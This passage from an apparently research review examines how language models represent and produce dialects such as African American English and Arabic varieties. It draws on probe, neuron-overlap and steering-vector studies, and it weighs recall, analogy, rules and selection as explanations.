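| Reversed from a random point | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| New random order for each sentence | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models learn possible and impossible languages about equally well. That holds for the first two rows but not for the fixed shuffle. The drop from GPT-2 to the smallest Qwen model is also bigger than the drop from the small to the large Qwen models, so Qwen's far more extensive pretraining may explain more of the improvement than its size does. Qwen had already learned English, so it mainly had to learn how the altered version differed, as a model does with a dialect of a language it has learned.

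In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), two of Kallini's co-authors argue that the pattern of successes and failures is more informative than a simple yes or no. They also point to an experiment in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian.

### What dialects look like inside a model

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Yang trained probes on nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The probes distinguished AAE from standard versions of reasoning problems with at least 99% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 86% even when Yang split the text into single letters. The models' activations therefore carry information about the variety, but a probe can't show whether the models use it.

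Yang also compared the activations for matching texts layer by layer. AAE and standard versions differed in the first layer, became much more similar in the middle layers and diverged again near the output. This would fit a model that processes content in a common form and handles the variety mainly near its input and output. But translations into other languages and standard text with typing errors followed similar curves, so the pattern isn't specific to dialects.

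Elozeiri and colleagues searched the Arabic models ALLaM and Fanar for *neurons*, individual units whose activations can be measured, that were active mainly for particular varieties. They compared MSA with the dialects of six cities. On a scale where 0 means no shared neurons and 1 means identical sets, the average overlap was:

| Comparison | ALLaM | Fanar |
|---|---|---|
| Two dialects | 0.40 | 0.55 |
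| A dialect and MSA | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The dialects share much that separates them from MSA, and each also has its own neurons. Neighbouring dialects, such as those of Doha and Riyadh, overlapped most. In ALLaM, about 70% of these neurons were in layers 29 to 31 of 32, close to where the model predicts the next word.

These neurons make up less than 1% of the units in the part of the model that the researchers searched, and they account for only 5% to 21% of the steering vectors that made these models write more dialect. Amplifying them made some replies to dialect prompts more dialectal but produced no dialect from MSA prompts. Adding the whole vector produced some dialect from MSA prompts, but the effect was limited. ALLaM scored 0.29 on ADI2 for Moroccan and 0.22 for Egyptian, while Fanar scored 0.10 and 0.06. Dialect in these models therefore seems to be spread over many units.

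A similar method works for AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* built a steering vector from AAE and standard tweets and added it at four layers. After an AAE opening, the steered models chose the AAE continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters added only 6 to 12 points. Three AAE speakers also compared continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They flagged 5% of the steered texts as exaggerated, compared with 35% of the unsteered ones. The speakers belonged to the research team, so some caution is warranted, but the difference is large. It suggests that a model that caricatures AAE can sometimes produce a better version of it.

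Successful steering doesn't show whether a model represents a dialect as a shift away from the standard or as a separate system. The researchers built the steering vectors by subtracting standard activations from dialect ones, so the result could only have been a shift. Steering can also change a model's output between separate languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) broke activations down into simpler components, found some that were active mainly for one language, and shifted the output towards that language by activating them.

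The overlap between neurons is better evidence because it doesn't depend on assuming a shift. It suggests a single system with a non-standard component that the dialects share and a smaller part for each dialect. So far, that evidence comes from two Arabic models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. A larger model, or one trained on much more text in a dialect, might represent that dialect more separately.

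### How the accounts fare on earlier results

Recall explains some failures well. GPT-4 decoded the shift ciphers that are common online and almost none of the others, and a small OLMo model answered a Klingon translation request with a famous greeting. But recall can't explain how GPT-4o translated Manchu after researchers replaced all its letters, or how a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini formed plurals in newly enciphered French.

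Analogy fits the results for varieties that resemble known ones. Models did much better on Interlingua than on Kotava, and dictionary entries with similar spellings helped Llama 3.3 define Mainz words. Analogy also explains why models can misread words made of familiar parts, such as *roping* on the incel forum. But a rule for decoding word parts would produce the same error, so these examples don't distinguish analogy from such a rule.

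The evidence that models apply rules is strongest where a researcher states the rule and the task needs only one. GPT-4o-mini learned enciphered plurals far better from explanations than from examples alone, which neither recall nor analogy predicts. The evidence is weaker where a model had to combine several rules or, as Aycock and colleagues found for Kalamang, use a whole grammar book.

Selection explains the borrowing of British spellings for Canadian English and how Fanar could write Egyptian Arabic when asked. It also fits ALLaM's behaviour under steering, because the first dialect words become part of the context and make further dialect more probable. It fits Fanar's behaviour under steering less well, because Fanar's dialect scores kept rising as the researchers steered more of the reply. Its own dialect words were apparently not enough to keep it writing in dialect.

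The uneven AAE rates are harder to explain by selection. If a model had learned AAE accurately and then selected it, "ain't" and habitual "be" should both have appeared at about the human rate, but Gemma overused one and underused the other. A model can select only from the versions of a variety it has learned, and Gemma may have selected something other than everyday speech, such as lyrics or imitations of AAE, or a mixture of these. That would also explain why Llama used "done" so differently in tweets and in interview-style text.

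Different accounts fit different cases. For a dialect with a fair amount of training text, selection seems to determine whether the model uses it, while recall and analogy probably shape much of the detail. For a language that barely appears in the training data, success depends more on copying words from the prompt and applying simple rules to them.

### Other explanations for the same failures

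Some failures may reveal little about generalisation. Post-training seems to have made the Command models use less dialect, but reward models don't consistently favour standard English. Yang gave ten of them the same problems in AAE and standard English, each with the correct answer. Eight had a significant bias, but on average they favoured standard English on algorithm problems and AAE on logic and planning. Post-training may therefore better explain why a model doesn't use a dialect than why it makes errors when it does.

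*Tokenisation* has less support as an explanation for the accuracy gap on AAE, since splitting the text into single letters after training did not close the gap. With either method of splitting, the next token was harder to predict in the AAE version in 93% of pairs. Tokenisation might matter more for a variety with very different spelling.

*Small or old models* are a serious alternative explanation, because most of the experiments that separate analogy, rules and selection used them. GPT-J and GPT-2 are many generations behind the frontier. The improvement in writing historical English from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra shows how much a failure can shrink. But size doesn't remove every gap. Yang also tested GPT-5.5, a commercial model from 2026, on the reasoning problems, and every model family did worse in AAE than in standard English. That test measured understanding, so it doesn't show whether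 GPT-5.5 writes AAE better than the 2024 models did.

*Poor metrics* can hide what a model has learned, as chrF does with word endings, or make scattered recall look like command of a dialect, as ADI2 does. Even an accurate score may not show which of the four accounts is right, because one model could get the same score by recalling common phrases as another gets by applying a rule.
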